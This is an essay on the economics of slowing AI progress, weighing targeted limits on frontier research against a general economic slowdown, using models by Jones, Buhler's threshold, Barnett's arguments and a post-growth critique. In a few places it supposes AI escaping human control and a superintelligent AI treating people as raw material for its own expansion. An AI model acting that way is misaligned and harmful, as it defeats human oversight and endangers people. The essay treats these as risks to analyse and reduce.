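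Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, considers a recession almost certain and probably worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom, and he expects several years of high unemployment. The earlier bust gives some support to Furman's milder forecast. Investment in information technology plunged in 2001 (Doms, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*), yet total output hardly fell. But Furman's forecast is less reassuring because his model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, and busts can also bankrupt lenders. Much of the borrowing for data centres now comes from bank syndicates and private funds that publish little, so outsiders don't know how far the losses would spread.

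Even if Furman is right, the example doesn't support a general slowdown. A crash in AI investment delays AI at little economic cost because it is targeted. A government could get the same effect by taxing or capping that investment directly, whereas raising interest rates would hurt home buyers long before it hurt companies that replace their chips every few years. A crash also has drawbacks of its own, since no one can end it when safety researchers have caught up, and it might be confined to one country. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term.

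### How much extinction risk growth is worth

How much a society should give up to slow AI depends on how it weighs prosperity against survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models this choice with an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of human extinction, δ, in every year of use. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

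δ × *v* < *g*

where *g* is the growth rate. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. With a risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, and they should never start.

In the 1% case, people should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as they get richer. Once *v* reaches 10, another year of AI is no longer worth the danger. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (economists also call it risk aversion). When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%. When γ is 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and people should continue with AI for 40 years.

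Jones also works out a version in which all the danger comes when people first switch the AI on. The last three columns show the highest one-time risk worth taking in that version, depending on what the AI delivers.

| γ | Years of use at 1% risk a year | Total risk accepted | One-time risk for 10% growth | One-time risk for infinite consumption | One-time risk for 10% growth and half the death rate |
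|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

(For the one-time risks, the first row uses a γ of 1.01.)

With a γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a person's life. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because the benefit and the danger can both be measured in deaths. An AI that halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would justify an extinction risk of more than one in four.

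Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a different model. With realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would often choose not to develop AI that can do all human work, unless the benefits of consumption have no upper limit. They also report that the heads of several leading AI companies have put the chance of human extinction at about 10% to 25%. If γ is 2, that risk is too high to accept for growth alone but acceptable for growth with much longer lives. So the case for accepting it depends largely on whether advanced AI would cure most diseases, and on whether people could get those cures more safely by waiting.

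Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration and left out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. In the model, an economy without advanced AI still grows by 2% a year. The model can therefore justify stopping AI, but not stopping everything else as well.

By the same formulas, a general slowdown that permanently cut consumption by 75% would be as bad as a 23% chance of extinction for people with a γ of 1, and as bad as a 50% chance for people with a γ of 2. With a γ of 3, living on a quarter of today's American consumption comes out as worse than extinction. Billions of people live on less and seem to find their lives worth living, so that last result mostly shows that the formula breaks down for such large falls. Still, the people who are most cautious about AI in Jones's model would also suffer most from a general slowdown, since a high γ means that losing income hurts a great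 deal.

### Whether enough danger would justify slowing everything

Buhler's threshold is the level of harm from AI past which slowing all progress is worthwhile. No such threshold need exist if people can restrain AI separately. The reader who raised this objection to *How bad would AI progress need to be for us to think* added that general progress might make such restraint easier. Perhaps people are now clever enough to build destructive AI but not yet wise enough to agree not to, in which case speeding up everything except AI would reduce the danger.

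If AI research continues and benefits from growth, Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of Buhler's threshold. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or 250 years of average consumption. Lowering output by 1% for ten years costs each person a tenth of a year's consumption, which at that value is equivalent to a 0.04% risk of death. As calculated earlier, it also delays AI by about three or four days. This is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.04 percentage points, so a full year of delay would have to reduce it by about 4 to 6 points. If people had to bear the loss for only three years, 1 to 2 points would be enough.

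This threshold is lower than one might expect, and some people's stated beliefs are well past it. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, strict safety rules cut the chance of permanently losing control of AI from 75% to 40%. Someone who accepts those numbers and thinks losing control would kill everyone has to take Buhler's question seriously.

But the rules in that example reduce the risk because companies put more effort into safety. A poorer world would probably spend less on everything, including safety research. The extra days would then help mainly with things that take a fixed amount of time, such as passing laws, so each day would be worth much less than the example suggests.

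Passing the threshold would also show only that a general slowdown is better than doing nothing. Any targeted measure that works gives the same delay for perhaps a hundredth of the cost, so it makes sense to exhaust those measures first. A country willing to lose 1% of its output to a slowdown could instead keep producing that output and spend it on safety research, inspections and defences against misuse. In the United States, this would come to about $320 billion a year. Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

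The remaining argument for slowing everything is that targeted restraint can't work. The mathematician John von Neumann made this argument in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that only ending all technological progress would stop the harmful ones. He wrote that attempts to keep military science separate succeed for perhaps half a decade. If the same is true of AI, a limit on frontier research will eventually fail. But von Neumann considered a ban on all technology even less realistic, and concluded that people would have to adapt as they went along. Clancy replies that if transformative AI is near, a few years of separation could be quite valuable. Frontier research also still needs large data centres, which are easier to find than a secret formula, though better algorithms may gradually reduce that need.

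### When AI becomes the source of growth

Matthew Barnett challenges the distinction between a targeted and a general slowdown in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*. People who want to pause AI often say that they favour technology and growth, with AI as the only exception. Barnett thinks this will become less believable as AI supplies more of the growth. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human workers would raise growth rates at least tenfold. Stopping AI would then stop nearly all growth, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held back most later technologies.

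Barnett's argument is about a future economy. In Furman's simulation, AI spending and share prices have added 0.6% to GDP so far. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports that Jones expects AI to contribute only modestly to growth in the medium term, even though he expects it to keep improving very rapidly. If Barnett is right about what comes later, that is a reason to carry out any pause early, while it would disrupt little.

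An early pause still delays everything that AI would have brought. Jones's comparison of deaths gives a rough measure of the harm. If advanced AI would eventually halve a yearly death rate of 1%, each year of delay means that an additional 0.5% of the population dies. To make up for that, a year's pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point. A reduction that large may seem plausible to someone who puts the total risk at 20%, but probably not to someone who puts it at 1%.

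One reader replied to Barnett that growth would rise well above 5% a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, because companies would keep adapting existing models to robots and other uses. The reader expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030. Barnett was very sceptical, pointing out that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need, partly to generate training data in simulations. He accepted that robotics would slow down less than language models.

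The forecast of 5% growth seems high, given how little AI has done for measured productivity so far. But Barnett's reply is an objection to limiting chips in particular. A rule that restricts only research on frontier models would leave robot makers with at least as many chips as before. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, it becomes more important that a slowdown restricts research rather than hardware. It also becomes more important to keep the slowdown short, since customers will have to wait for better models however it is designed.

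### Growth as a cause of the danger

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that growth itself is part of the problem. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for well-being within environmental limits. They write that making an AI system follow human values is already hard, and becomes harder in an economy that doesn't follow those values. Companies compete for profit and market share, so they release systems too quickly. They also fear that a superintelligent AI trained on the idea of endless growth could come to treat people as raw material for its own expansion.

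O'Neill and colleagues' argument about competition is convincing. It explains why companies that say they fear AI keep building it, and why governments that depend on growth are slow to restrain them. Their argument about training is weaker. Developers train models to predict text and complete tasks, and a model doesn't adopt a country's economic policy as its goal just because it was built there. Rivalry also doesn't require a growth-oriented market economy. The Soviet Union didn't have a market economy, but it still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. O'Neill and colleagues don't estimate how much safer AI would be in a post-growth economy.

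Many of their recommendations also don't require a smaller economy. They propose compute budgets, limits on data centres' energy use, non-profit ownership of AI companies, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. They prefer specialised tools, such as DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, to systems that act on their own. Several of these are targeted slowdowns that someone who wants rapid growth in everything else could support. A country with enough political will to give up growth as an aim could surely pass a limit on compute, and do so much sooner.

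The disagreement would matter more if AI made growth explode. O'Neill and colleagues expect higher consumption to cancel any savings from better technology, so that growth of 10% or 20% a year could ruin the environment even if the AI stayed under control. Someone who shares that fear has a reason to limit growth that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, and restricting frontier research alone might not satisfy them.

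### Slowing people down without telling them

The commenter on Buhler's post who wanted to slow the whole economy planned to do it through two popular policies. The commenter thought the policies were so popular only because most of their supporters hadn't noticed that they would slow the economy, and called the idea "almost-dishonorable".

The word "almost" seems generous. There is nothing wrong with people who favour different policies working together for different reasons. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht describes the movement for an AI pause as a mixture of people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. They disagree about a lot, but they all openly want to intervene in the pace of AI. The commenter's plan, by contrast, works only if its supporters don't find out what they are supporting. Most Americans want a growing economy, so many of them would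 presumably change their minds if they knew.

The plan would also achieve very little through its deception. If the two policies together lowered output by 1%, they would delay AI by about four days. If people discovered the plan's real purpose, opponents could portray every later proposal to limit AI as a hidden attack on living standards. If even a single serious limit were voted down as a result, the lost delay could be far longer than four days.

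Consent is also a problem for people who want AI to develop faster. Barnett compares AI to farming, which most people today are glad of even though it destroyed the world of the hunter-gatherers. Readers objected that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, but were replaced by farmers who multiplied and moved onto their land. Barnett answered that most of humanity isn't developing AI either, so in an important sense only a few people are making the choice. That is true, but it supports the readers' objection that the people affected don't get to choose.

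A general slowdown would harm some people who have no say in it, such as workers in poor countries who make goods for richer ones. Jones notes that people with low incomes have more reason to accept AI's risks, because higher consumption would improve their lives so much. A rich country that shrank its economy for safety would lower these workers' incomes for the sake of a degree of caution they might not share. A limit on frontier research would reduce their incomes much less, and a government can defend it in public. The federal moratorium bill, whatever its economic faults, lists AI safeguards among its conditions, so voters can see what its sponsors want.
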